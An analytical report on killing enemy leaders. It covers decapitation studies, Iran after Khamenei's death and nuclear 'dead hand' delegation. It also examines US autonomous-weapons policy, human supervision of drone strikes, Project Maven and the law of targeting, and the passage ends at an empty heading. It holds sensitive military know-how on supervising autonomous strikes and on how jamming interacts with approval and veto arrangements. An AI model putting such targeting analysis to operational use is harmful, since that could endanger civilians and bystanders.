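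Johnston studied 118 attempts to kill or capture top insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Forty-six of the attempts succeeded. Luck often decides whether a leader escapes, so he used the failed attempts as a comparison group. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in the year of a successful attempt than in the year of a failed one, and the government was 32 points more likely to win (confidence interval about 18 to 46 points). Johnston found little evidence that failed attempts backfired.

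### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Suppose a group has a 3 percent chance of ending in any year, and losing its leader makes that chance five times as high. About 28 percent of groups that lost their leaders would end within two years, compared with 6 percent of those that kept them. Price would see a large effect, while Jordan would see a policy that failed because 72 percent of the targeted groups survived.

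Price objects that a two-year limit is arbitrary and compares it to rejecting chemotherapy because of its early side effects. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, replies that if a group collapses ten years after losing its leader, something else may have caused the collapse. Both points are reasonable, but the time limit can't be the whole explanation, because Price also ran a version of the analysis in which the effect stopped after two years, and groups that had lost a leader were still more likely to end.

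The studies also count different events. Jordan included leaders just below the top, whose loss would probably matter less. She counted each incident separately, so a group that lost five leaders before it collapsed would count as four failures and one success.

Simple comparisons between groups that lost leaders and groups that did not can also mislead. A group that lasts for decades has more time to lose a leader, so losing leaders can look like a cause of long life. Governments may also catch leaders when a group is already failing, which would make the policy look more effective than it is. Johnston's method avoids much of this bias if luck decided which attempts succeeded. His successes and failures were similar in national wealth, type of government and terrain, though the successes tended to be in more populous countries. Jordan answers that insurgents are a different population from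 terrorist groups, and that Johnston's data stop in 2003, before many attacks that failed to destroy their targets' organisations.

Later work has not settled the dispute. Jordan's 2019 book *Leadership Decapitation* expanded the data to 1,276 cases from 1970 to 2016 and found no statistically significant effect on whether groups survived. Attacks by the most active groups increased. Jordan argues that groups survive when they have a working bureaucracy, local support and an ideology that doesn't depend on one person to explain it. Together, the studies suggest that removing the top leader can help defeat a young group with no obvious successor, but is much less effective against an old one with deputies ready to take over.

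This evidence gives no special reason to use aircraft. Price could not distinguish the effect of killing a leader from the effect of capturing one, or even of the leader resigning. In Johnston's data, raids and sweeps removed the leader in 64 percent of attempts, while combat operations, a category that includes air strikes, did so in 32 percent. Raiders may have had easier targets, but they can also take prisoners. Johnston notes that the Italian authorities used information from captured Red Brigades leaders to dismantle the rest of the group.

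### Leaders of states

There have been too few foreign air strikes against heads of state to run the same statistics on them. Vox's *World leaders are almost never killed in war* calls the killing of Ali Khamenei almost unprecedented in modern warfare. The closest study is *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, which compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. It found that killing an autocrat tended to move the country towards democracy. But few of those attackers were foreign air forces, and a country may react very differently when an enemy kills its leader in a war.

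Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (2026) uses historical cases instead. It argues that a leader's death can bring down a government if power is concentrated in that person, senior officials are losing faith in the system and there is no tested way to choose a successor. Its one suggestive example is Nazi Germany, where resistance collapsed soon after Hitler died. But Soviet troops were already in Berlin when Hitler killed himself, so it is hard to separate the effect of his death from that of military defeat.

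According to the same article, a government can survive its leader's death and still change policy. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power after Stalin died, but within three years Nikita Khrushchev had denounced him and reversed major policies. An attacker who wants a different policy might therefore benefit even if the regime stays in power, though the new policy could also be worse.

Just after Khamenei's death, the political scientist Robert Pape argued that an outside attack turns a leader into a martyr and forces the successor to show resolve. His main example is Chechnya, where Russian missiles killed the separatist leader Dzhokhar Dudayev in April 1996. Pape says power then shifted to commanders who were more willing to escalate.

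The months that followed fit this account only partly. Chechen fighters retook their capital, Grozny, that August, so the killing did not end the resistance. But Aslan Maskhadov, the Chechen commander who then negotiated Russia's withdrawal, won the presidential election the next January. Pape was also Jordan's adviser and helped choose her original research topic, so their conclusions are not entirely independent.

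### Iran after Khamenei

Khamenei was 86, and Iran had begun planning for a change of leader after the war of June 2025, according to *Decapitation Without Collapse* by IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan. An interim council took over quickly and governed until Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father. Vatanka (2026), in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime*, thought the succession mattered less than the Revolutionary Guards' tighter hold on power.

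For months it was unclear how much the new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, decided. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported on July 1 that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures had led the country since the killing, and that Mojtaba had yet to appear in public. By early June he had issued about a dozen written messages, which repeated his father's confrontational ideology, according to an AFP report in SpaceWar's *Mojtaba Khamenei*. He missed his father's weeklong funeral (Bezhan, *What Mojtaba Khamenei's Absence From Father's Funeral Reveals About New Islamic Republic*). By December, Azizi judged in *Tehran Games* (2026) that he was consolidating power and that hardliners close to him were rising.

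President Donald Trump gave a more favourable account in June, saying the war had removed two sets of leaders and the third was "very rational" and "not radicalized". Iran accepted a ceasefire in the spring but was fighting again in July, so its conduct doesn't clearly support either view.

One case can't show what killing a supreme leader does. The strike that killed Khamenei also opened a major war and killed much of the military command the same morning, so nobody can separate the effect of his death from the effects of the war and the other deaths. He was 86 and would probably have needed a successor fairly soon anyway. Nine months is also a short time to judge, since Khrushchev's reversal of Stalin's policies took years. The case does show that this government could lose its leader and continue to fight, which weakens any plan that relies on a quick collapse.

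Iran had also arranged for its forces to act without orders from the top. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, the Revolutionary Guards set out a "mosaic defence" in 2005 and reorganised into 31 provincial commands in 2008. They wanted to avoid a rapid collapse like that of Saddam Hussein's centralised command in 2003. Each provincial command has its own intelligence and supplies, and is authorised in advance to carry out contingency operations.

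In a commentary for the think tank CEPA, Enrique Dans predicts, without offering evidence, that leaders who know they are personal targets will hide, disconnect and delegate to smaller circles. Mojtaba's absence from public life fits this prediction, but his reported wounds could also explain it.

### Perimeter and the North Korean law

Delegation has much higher stakes when the weapons are nuclear. If only one person can order a launch, an enemy who kills that person first might hope to escape retaliation. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan therefore authorized subordinates to launch in various circumstances (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025).

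The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, a network of sensors monitored Soviet territory for the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If that link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

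Perimeter automatically assessed whether the leaders were probably dead, and a person then decided whether to launch. The system also required two signs of attack, a nuclear explosion and a broken communications link. A conventional missile that killed the Soviet leader in the Kremlin would have produced at most the second. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's strategic missile forces, said in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter was still on duty.

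North Korea's law of September 2022 sets a lower threshold. It gives Kim Jong Un sole power over nuclear weapons, but if an enemy attack, nuclear or not, endangers their command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan fixed in advance. A separate clause allows nuclear use if North Korea judges that an attack on its leaders is imminent. The law doesn't specify whether "automatically" means by a machine or by officers with standing orders, or how anyone would establish that the command system was in danger.

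The choice between officers and machines depends partly on whom the leader trusts. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that automation lets a small number of trusted people keep control, which could appeal to a government that fears a coup. But a machine may follow its rules in a situation that its designers never imagined. Delegating to officers also carries a risk of error. Suppose a state gave launch authority to 31 commanders, as many as Iran has provincial commands, and each had one chance in 1,000 of launching by mistake in a given year. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 3 percent a year.

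### An unseen aircraft near a nuclear capital

These arrangements suggest an argument against autonomous leadership strikes that applies even if the weapon hits the right person. A leader who believes that an undetectable armed aircraft may be waiting nearby can't count on any warning before he dies, so he gives officers or machines the power to retaliate without him. This makes a nuclear launch by mistake more likely, including in a crisis in which nobody was trying to kill him.

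The RQ-170 flights over bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, a nuclear state, are some evidence that an aircraft could wait unseen. But no armed aircraft is publicly known to have waited undetected near a nuclear state's capital.

The link between fear and delegation has better support. Perimeter, the American delegations of authority and Iran's provincial commands were all preparations for a sudden loss of leaders or of contact with them. Horowitz and colleagues argue in general terms that the more a state fears losing its ability to retaliate, the more attractive it will find risky automation. Their argument is theoretical, and none of these examples was a response to an autonomous aircraft, so extending the pattern to such aircraft is an inference, though a plausible one.

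The last step, from delegation to a mistaken launch, has the least direct evidence because no such launch has ever happened, but it is clear how one could. American units disrupted communications before the strike on Khamenei. An attacker in a limited war might do the same with no plan to kill a leader, and officers or software cut off from the capital could wrongly treat the leadership as dead. Perimeter's requirement for a nuclear explosion gave some protection against that mistake, but the North Korean law has no similar requirement.

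Stealth and endurance cause most of this fear, and autonomy adds little. A leader who can't detect an aircraft can't tell whether it is being flown remotely. Autonomy matters more if the two sides start to negotiate. A government can order a remotely piloted aircraft home as part of a deal, but it can't recall one that has no data link. It would have to persuade a frightened opponent that the aircraft was programmed to return by a certain hour.

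The fear is also much older than autonomous weapons. The Soviet Union built Perimeter during the Cold War because of nuclear missiles, and missiles still give leaders good reason to worry. In 2016 South Korea announced that it would answer a nuclear attack with precision missiles and special forces aimed at North Korea's leadership. North Korea passed its law six years later. The threat to Kim therefore came before the law and did not depend on aircraft waiting overhead, although this sequence doesn't prove that the threat caused the law.

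A waiting aircraft would still shorten the warning by about seven minutes compared with a ballistic missile fired from 1,000 kilometres away. Those seven minutes could be enough for a leader with good early-warning radars and satellites to reach a shelter or order a response. A leader without them may lose almost no warning, since he would learn of either weapon when it hit. The aircraft would therefore probably change the calculations of Russia or China more than those of North Korea, although Russia and China have larger arsenals that are harder to destroy in one attack. Better automated warning could instead give leaders more time and less reason to delegate, as Horowitz and colleagues suggest.

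Delegation may also deter the attack, because an enemy who believes that killing Kim would set off a nuclear strike has a strong reason to leave him alone. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a related idea in experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and one of several Russian threats meant to stop NATO from helping. All three experiments gave at least some evidence that a nuclear threat was more credible or more effective when an automated system would carry it out, though the results were inconsistent.

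The scenario involved an invader's threat, so it is only a rough guide to retaliation for a leader's death. Automation may matter more after a leader dies, when the person who made the threat can no longer carry it out. Respondents in the public samples also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of parliament did not. If politicians generally take that risk less seriously than voters do, they may be too willing to build such systems.

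Deterrence also works only if the enemy knows about the arrangement. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter largely secret during the Cold War, so the system lost much of its value as a deterrent. North Korea published its law, and a government planning a strike on Kim would have to take it seriously. But publishing the law would not prevent a launch after a false report that he is dead.

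## US Directive 3000.09 and the human in or on the loop

The US military's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 and the Pentagon revised in January 2023. The directive does not require a human in the loop, so an aircraft could find and kill a leader without anyone approving that particular attack, provided that senior officials had approved the weapon and it met the legal and testing requirements.

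### What counts as human judgement

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons by what people decide, not by how advanced the software is. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected, but its software can find, rank and track potential targets and steer the weapon. The directive counts operator-supervised weapons, which have a human on the loop, as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, even though that person can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

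The directive requires weapons in every category to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 government white paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. Human judgment can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. The decision to send an aircraft to look for a particular man in one district for one night might qualify.

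Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator to be in the loop. It defines weapons that need no further human input and sets out how officials should approve them. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official claimed in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the official may have been describing current practice. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so.

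The 2023 revision kept most of this. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw it, called it "not a major policy change" and told reporters that the directive prohibits no particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The document grew from 15 pages to 24, mainly because the revision added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart of the approval process and a working group to advise on that process.

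The directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft, such as an RQ-170 watching a compound, to munitions that an operator guides manually, including laser-guided ones, or to systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets to people therefore seems exempt, even if those people accept nearly every recommendation.

### Testing and senior review

Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must retest it after software changes, and engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but sets no maximum error rate, and it specifies that minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

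Sufficient confidence in a weapon that recognises one person would take a great deal of testing. To be 95 percent confident that the software mistakes fewer than one stranger in 1,000 for the leader, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Even a perfect score against volunteers at an American test range would be weak evidence of how the software would perform in a foreign capital, where the people it is most likely to mistake for the leader are the leader's relatives and doubles.

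Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

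The exemptions for defensive weapons would not cover a weapon that attacks a leader. The Air Force also could not reprogram a drone approved for hunting radars to hunt a person without a new review, because a substantial change in the intended targets requires one.

However, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Commanders might request a waiver if, for example, they had an unexpected chance to kill an enemy leader. The separate requirements for testing and human judgement would still apply, and the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

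### The update ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the national security agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and, as CSIS notes, ordered a review every year afterward. The policy had become a public issue in February, when the AI company Anthropic refused to remove safeguards that prevented the use of its Claude model in surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

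The deadline fell on September 3. No revised directive had become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest one available and any changes are unknown. The Pentagon could have finished the update without publishing it. It must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change, but that would not necessarily make the new text public. The rules will matter more if the Pentagon meets its target of having an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for its drone forces, in initial operation by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that target.

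Analysts had suggested two changes. Just Security called on the Pentagon to explain how narrowly an operator must define a group of targets for a weapon to count as semi-autonomous. CSIS proposed treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as part of the weapon. This would be the bigger change, because it could bring programs that suggest targets to human planners under the directive's testing and review rules.

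The Senate's June draft of the defence bill would have barred the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It did not define those levels, so it would have written the directive's standard into law but left it flexible. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to make the human role a legal requirement.

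### Three ways to supervise a leadership strike

Suppose an air force wants to kill a leader who is staying somewhere in a defended city. It could choose the target before launch and let the aircraft attack without further contact. It could have the aircraft find a possible target, send a picture and wait for approval. Or it could let the aircraft select the target and attack unless a supervisor vetoes the strike.

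If planners choose a building before launch, the weapon is semi-autonomous, like most cruise missiles. The classification is less clear if they choose a person and leave the aircraft to find him. The directive's glossary defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target", which gives some support for treating the aircraft's recognition of him as part of selection. But it also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to use software for "identifying potential targets", as long as an operator keeps control of the decision.

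The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if their users follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in the sensor's view when it switches on. That could be true of a lone car in a desert, but on a city street dozens of other people would be in view, and the aircraft would have to choose among them. It therefore seems better to classify the aircraft as an autonomous weapon.

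| Arrangement | What a person decides | Link needed at the moment of attack? | US category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building chosen before launch | The location | No | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Person chosen before launch, aircraft searches | Who to look for, and where | No | Probably autonomous | Probably |
| Aircraft waits for approval | Whether to attack | Yes | Semi-autonomous | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
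| Aircraft attacks unless vetoed | Whether to stop the attack | Yes, or the veto is useless | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |

The same aircraft can fall into different categories of human control depending on how it is operated. A 2021 United Nations report said that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, may have been used against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to an operator. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drone had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. The manufacturer disputes this and says a person is supposed to carry out the attack.

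### Why silence weakens supervision

The aircraft must send a picture and receive a command whether the operator has to approve an attack or can only veto it. Sending the picture is the bigger problem for an aircraft meant to stay hidden, because its transmissions can be detected. If it keeps radio silence, the operator loses the view needed to supervise it.

An aircraft keeping radio silence can still receive messages, so commanders could recall it if the two governments agreed to a ceasefire or a source reported that the leader had left. But they could not judge the scene for themselves or know whether the aircraft had received the order. Jamming could also block the order, and it is likely to be strongest near the leader's residence.

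If a human's message never arrives, an aircraft that needs approval does not attack, while one that attacks unless vetoed goes ahead. Jamming the first kind may save the leader, but jamming the second only removes the person who might have prevented a mistake. An air force might choose the veto arrangement because it makes jamming less useful to the enemy, though bystanders would suffer much of the harm from any resulting mistakes.

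A slow supervisor is also more dangerous when they can only veto an attack than when they must approve it. If they take 20 seconds to recognise that the man in the picture is the leader's brother, they will prevent the mistake if the aircraft is waiting for approval, but not if it attacks after 10 seconds without a veto. Giving the supervisor longer would help, though the leader might leave in the meantime.

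Oversight becomes harder when one person supervises several aircraft. Suppose one person watches four aircraft, each of which reports a possible match at random about once an hour, and each match takes five minutes to check. The chance that another match arrives during any one check is 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28 percent. An aircraft that needs approval will wait until the supervisor is free, but one that attacks unless vetoed may finish its attack before anyone looks at the picture.

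### When contact is lost

Under the 2012 version of the directive, an uncrewed aircraft with semi-autonomous weapons that lost its communications link could not select and attack a target that a person had not already chosen. The 2023 version has no separate clause on this, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leads to much the same result, because a weapon that attacks targets nobody has selected is not semi-autonomous.

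The current text gives less guidance on autonomous weapons. They must complete an attack within a time and area that fit their commanders' intentions, or else break off or get further input from an operator. The directive also lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce the likelihood of failures and the harm they do. It does not require an aircraft to abort as soon as it loses contact. If commanders intended the aircraft to attack without contact, and it is still within the intended time and area, it can apparently proceed.

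The aircraft's behavior after losing its link can also change how the directive classifies it. An aircraft that waits for approval avoids senior review only if it has no mode intended for use as an autonomous weapon. If engineers add a setting that lets it attack when approval cannot reach it, the three officials have to review it, so the choice between aborting and proceeding is a policy decision as well as a technical one.

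A simple model compares aborting with proceeding when the link is down. Let p be the chance that the link is down when the aircraft finds a match, q the chance that the match is correct, and s the share of wrong matches that a human reviewer would catch. Assume that the reviewer never blocks a correct match. If the aircraft aborts whenever it has no link, its chance of attacking the leader is (1 − p)q and its chance of attacking somebody else is (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − s). If it proceeds without a link, those chances rise to q and (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − s) + p(1 − q).

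With p at 50 percent, q at 80 percent and a reviewer who catches 90 percent of wrong matches, proceeding raises the chance of attacking the leader from 40 to 80 percent and the chance of attacking the wrong person from 1 to 11 percent. If the reviewer catches nothing, the chance of attacking the wrong person rises from 10 to 20 percent. Proceeding therefore increases this risk proportionally more when an air force's human review is good.

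Aborting also carries risks. The leader may escape for good, and the aircraft still has to get home through air defences. A loitering munition that cannot land has to come down somewhere, possibly in the same city. These risks justify planning the abort carefully, but they do not justify attacking a person whom nobody has identified.

Continuing a strike after the link fails is easier to defend when a person has just seen the target. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 loitering munition could keep pursuing a selected target if the link failed, but a human pilot flew most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the targets on their screens, and the drones could carry on after losing the signal. In both cases the human decision was very recent. The Spiderweb drones were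 also attacking airfields, where a civilian is unlikely to take the place of a parked bomber within seconds.

### What an earlier decision can still cover

Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a clearly defined group, so the weapon starts out semi-autonomous. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation, or who would be responsible if they attacked the wrong ones.

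A leader is harder to track than a tank formation. Someone walking at 5 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 1.7 kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of about 9 square kilometres. After two hours the area is more than 300 square kilometres, and far larger if the person travels by car. A planner who decided on a target after seeing the leader in a courtyard two hours ago therefore knows little about where the leader is now.

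An attacker's willingness to kill a particular leader will rarely change within a few hours. Commanders can also decide in advance how many bystanders they would put at risk and which buildings to avoid, but they cannot know who will be beside the leader during the attack. Counting the people it detects would help an aircraft follow a limit on bystanders, but it cannot count people behind a wall.

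The order to kill Ali Khamenei came about nine and a half hours before the missiles hit. It was still valid then because intelligence had confirmed the meeting, and for most of the flight to the launch point commanders could have recalled the pilots. If an aircraft has no crew or data link, the safest substitute is a narrow permission. Commanders could allow it to attack only in one courtyard and only for one hour, after which it would leave. This fits the directive's limits on time and area, but it gives up much of the advantage of an aircraft that can wait for 34 hours. To use all 34 hours, commanders would need either a broader permission that left more decisions to the machine or a link to renew the narrow one.

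### Project Maven in Somalia

The case for keeping a data link depends on people catching mistakes. The best-known attempt to study this in real strikes concerns Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software detects people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and combines data from many sensors. Maven helps people find targets faster but does not fire weapons, so it is a test of how well human review works when software suggests the targets.

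*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), a study by the journalist Shabibi published with the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm. It compares the two years before the software arrived at a US base in Somalia with the two years after. The journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* dates that arrival to December 2017. The deaths per strike below are calculated from the summary of the study's results in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

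| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike. Faster target searches could plausibly have contributed to the number of strikes, since finding more targets was one of Maven's aims.

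The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. The proportion rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same. The death counts are also minimums, and they would be affected if local people and reporters became more or less able to document strikes.

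A bigger problem is that the rules for human approval changed at about the same time. In March 2017 Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this lowered the standard for a strike from near certainty to reasonable certainty that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on more of the work. About nine months of the "before" period fell under the looser standard, so the study doesn't cleanly compare strict rules with loose ones either.

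The figures therefore cannot separate the effect of faster software from that of weaker human checks. A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same months. Nobody outside the government can do that, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes involved the software. The study acknowledges these other causes and does not claim to prove that Maven killed more civilians. Its findings still weaken the argument in a 2018 US government paper that automated target identification can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties, since Somalia was an early chance for that benefit to appear.

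The early software was also poor at detecting objects. Manson reports that in new terrain and uncertain conditions, the first models were less than 30 percent accurate, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained Maven on thousands of hours of drone video from that country (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Today's models recognise objects much better, so the Somali results are a poor guide to current accuracy. They are more useful for understanding what happens when a military gets more targets and relaxes its checks on them at the same time.

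A correct detection can still lead to a disputed attack, as happened in Syria in October 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha, and most surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in helicopters. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

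If Barakat is right, Maven found the vehicle but nobody established who was in it. A person made the decision during a raid, when a vehicle approaching at night might well have been a threat. Such pressure is normal in an operation against a leader, and a formal requirement for approval does not remove it.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the day Khamenei died, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, including over 100 children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Other counts range from 155 to more than 175.

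The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was once inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images examined by Amnesty International show that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. NOTUS reports that the military had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. An initial US inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon had not published a final conclusion by July, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*.

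AI's role in the strike is less certain. Foreign Policy In Focus writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so it probably had some part in this one. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. No public evidence shows that either system proposed the school as a target, failed to detect the wall or led a person to approve the strike. The outdated label could have caused the same mistake without AI.

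Lawfare argues that focusing on AI is a mistake because the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was deeply flawed with or without it. That seems right about the cause of this strike, as far as anyone outside the inquiry can tell. But software can make a flawed process more dangerous by passing more targets through it.

Critics at a Washington hearing in September similarly warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Jan Egeland, head of the Norwegian Refugee Council, gives the same warning in the foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026). A thousand attacks in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds, which seems far too fast for careful review.

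However, planners can check fixed targets before a war starts. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. The school had been outside the wall for about a decade. If planners chose the target in advance, as is normal for a Tomahawk, the failure had more to do with whether anyone looked at recent images than with having only seconds to decide.

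More reviewers help only if they have different information. If two people each miss 10 percent of errors independently, both miss the same error only 1 percent of the time. If both rely on the same outdated label, the second reviewer adds almost nothing. A supervisor who sees only a picture and a name supplied by the aircraft's software also adds almost nothing.

A Tomahawk aimed at a target that people chose before launch counts as semi-autonomous under US policy, so the Pentagon would normally class this strike as having a human in the loop. Of the three arrangements for a leadership strike, it most resembles the one in which a planner picks a building in advance. A remote crew watching the site beforehand might have noticed a school, but somebody would have had to assign an aircraft and give the crew the authority to call off the strike.

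## The law on targeting leaders and the 2026 UN talks

A weapon can pass every review in the US directive and still be used for an unlawful killing. International law treats whether a state may use force against another country separately from whether its forces may attack a particular person. A general can be a lawful target even in a war that his enemy had no right to start. Even a valid claim of self-defence does not allow a state to kill its enemy's culture minister.

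### When a state may use force

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Council immediately. A government can also consent to a foreign strike on its territory.

Governments disagree about when a state may use force to stop an attack that has not happened yet. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the Caroline, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster argued that the need to act had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The United States and Britain now use a looser test, in which they also consider how serious the expected attack would be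 and whether there will be another chance to stop it.

The last-chance argument is harder to make for an aircraft with long endurance, because an attacker who can keep a weapon above a leader for 34 hours will almost always have other chances. The justification can also lapse during the wait. If the leader calls off the planned attack, the other state may lose its right to strike, but an aircraft with no data link would continue its mission.

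### Which leaders are lawful targets

In an armed conflict, one side may attack the other's combatants at any time, even when they are asleep, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Planning a particular attack counts as direct participation, but making speeches in favour of the war does not. Under guidance published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2009, members of an armed group who have a continuous fighting role, which can include its commanders, may be targeted for as long as they hold that role.

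Heads of state are harder to classify because many are civilians who command armies. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* allows attacks on a civilian leader whose job includes operational command of the armed forces. By that standard, an enemy could lawfully attack the US president in wartime, but not a monarch with a ceremonial role. Ali Khamenei was commander-in-chief under Iran's constitution, so on the American view he was probably a lawful target once a conflict existed. Whether Israel and the United States had the right to attack Iran is a separate legal question.

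The leader's status also affects how long a weapon may wait. A uniformed general remains a lawful target throughout a 34-hour wait. A politician who takes part in planning for an afternoon and then goes home may have regained protection by the time the aircraft finds him, and a camera can't show whether he has.

Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows a state to kill someone only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life, so a planned killing is very hard to justify.

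### The American ban on assassination

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in December 1981, forbids anyone working for the US government to "engage in, or conspire to engage in, assassination". President Gerald Ford had issued the first version in 1976, after a Senate committee exposed CIA plots against Fidel Castro and other foreign leaders. Ford's order covered "political assassination", and President Jimmy Carter removed the word "political" in 1978.

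None of these orders defines assassination, so governments could interpret the ban narrowly. The most influential interpretation comes from a 1989 memorandum by W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer. Parks concluded that killing a lawful target in wartime, or a person who poses an immediate threat in peacetime, is not assassination, even if the attackers choose the target by name. He cited the shooting-down of Admiral Yamamoto's aircraft in 1943 as one example. The Clinton administration took a similar position on Osama bin Laden, and in 2012 Attorney General Eric Holder argued that "assassination" was the wrong word for lawful killings in self-defence.

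On this reading, the order adds little to international law, because it prohibits only killings that would be unlawful anyway. As this is an executive order, a president can also change it without Congress. It probably still discourages officials from proposing a peacetime murder, but it would not stop a strike on a leader that government lawyers had classified as self-defence.

### The killing of Qassem Soleimani

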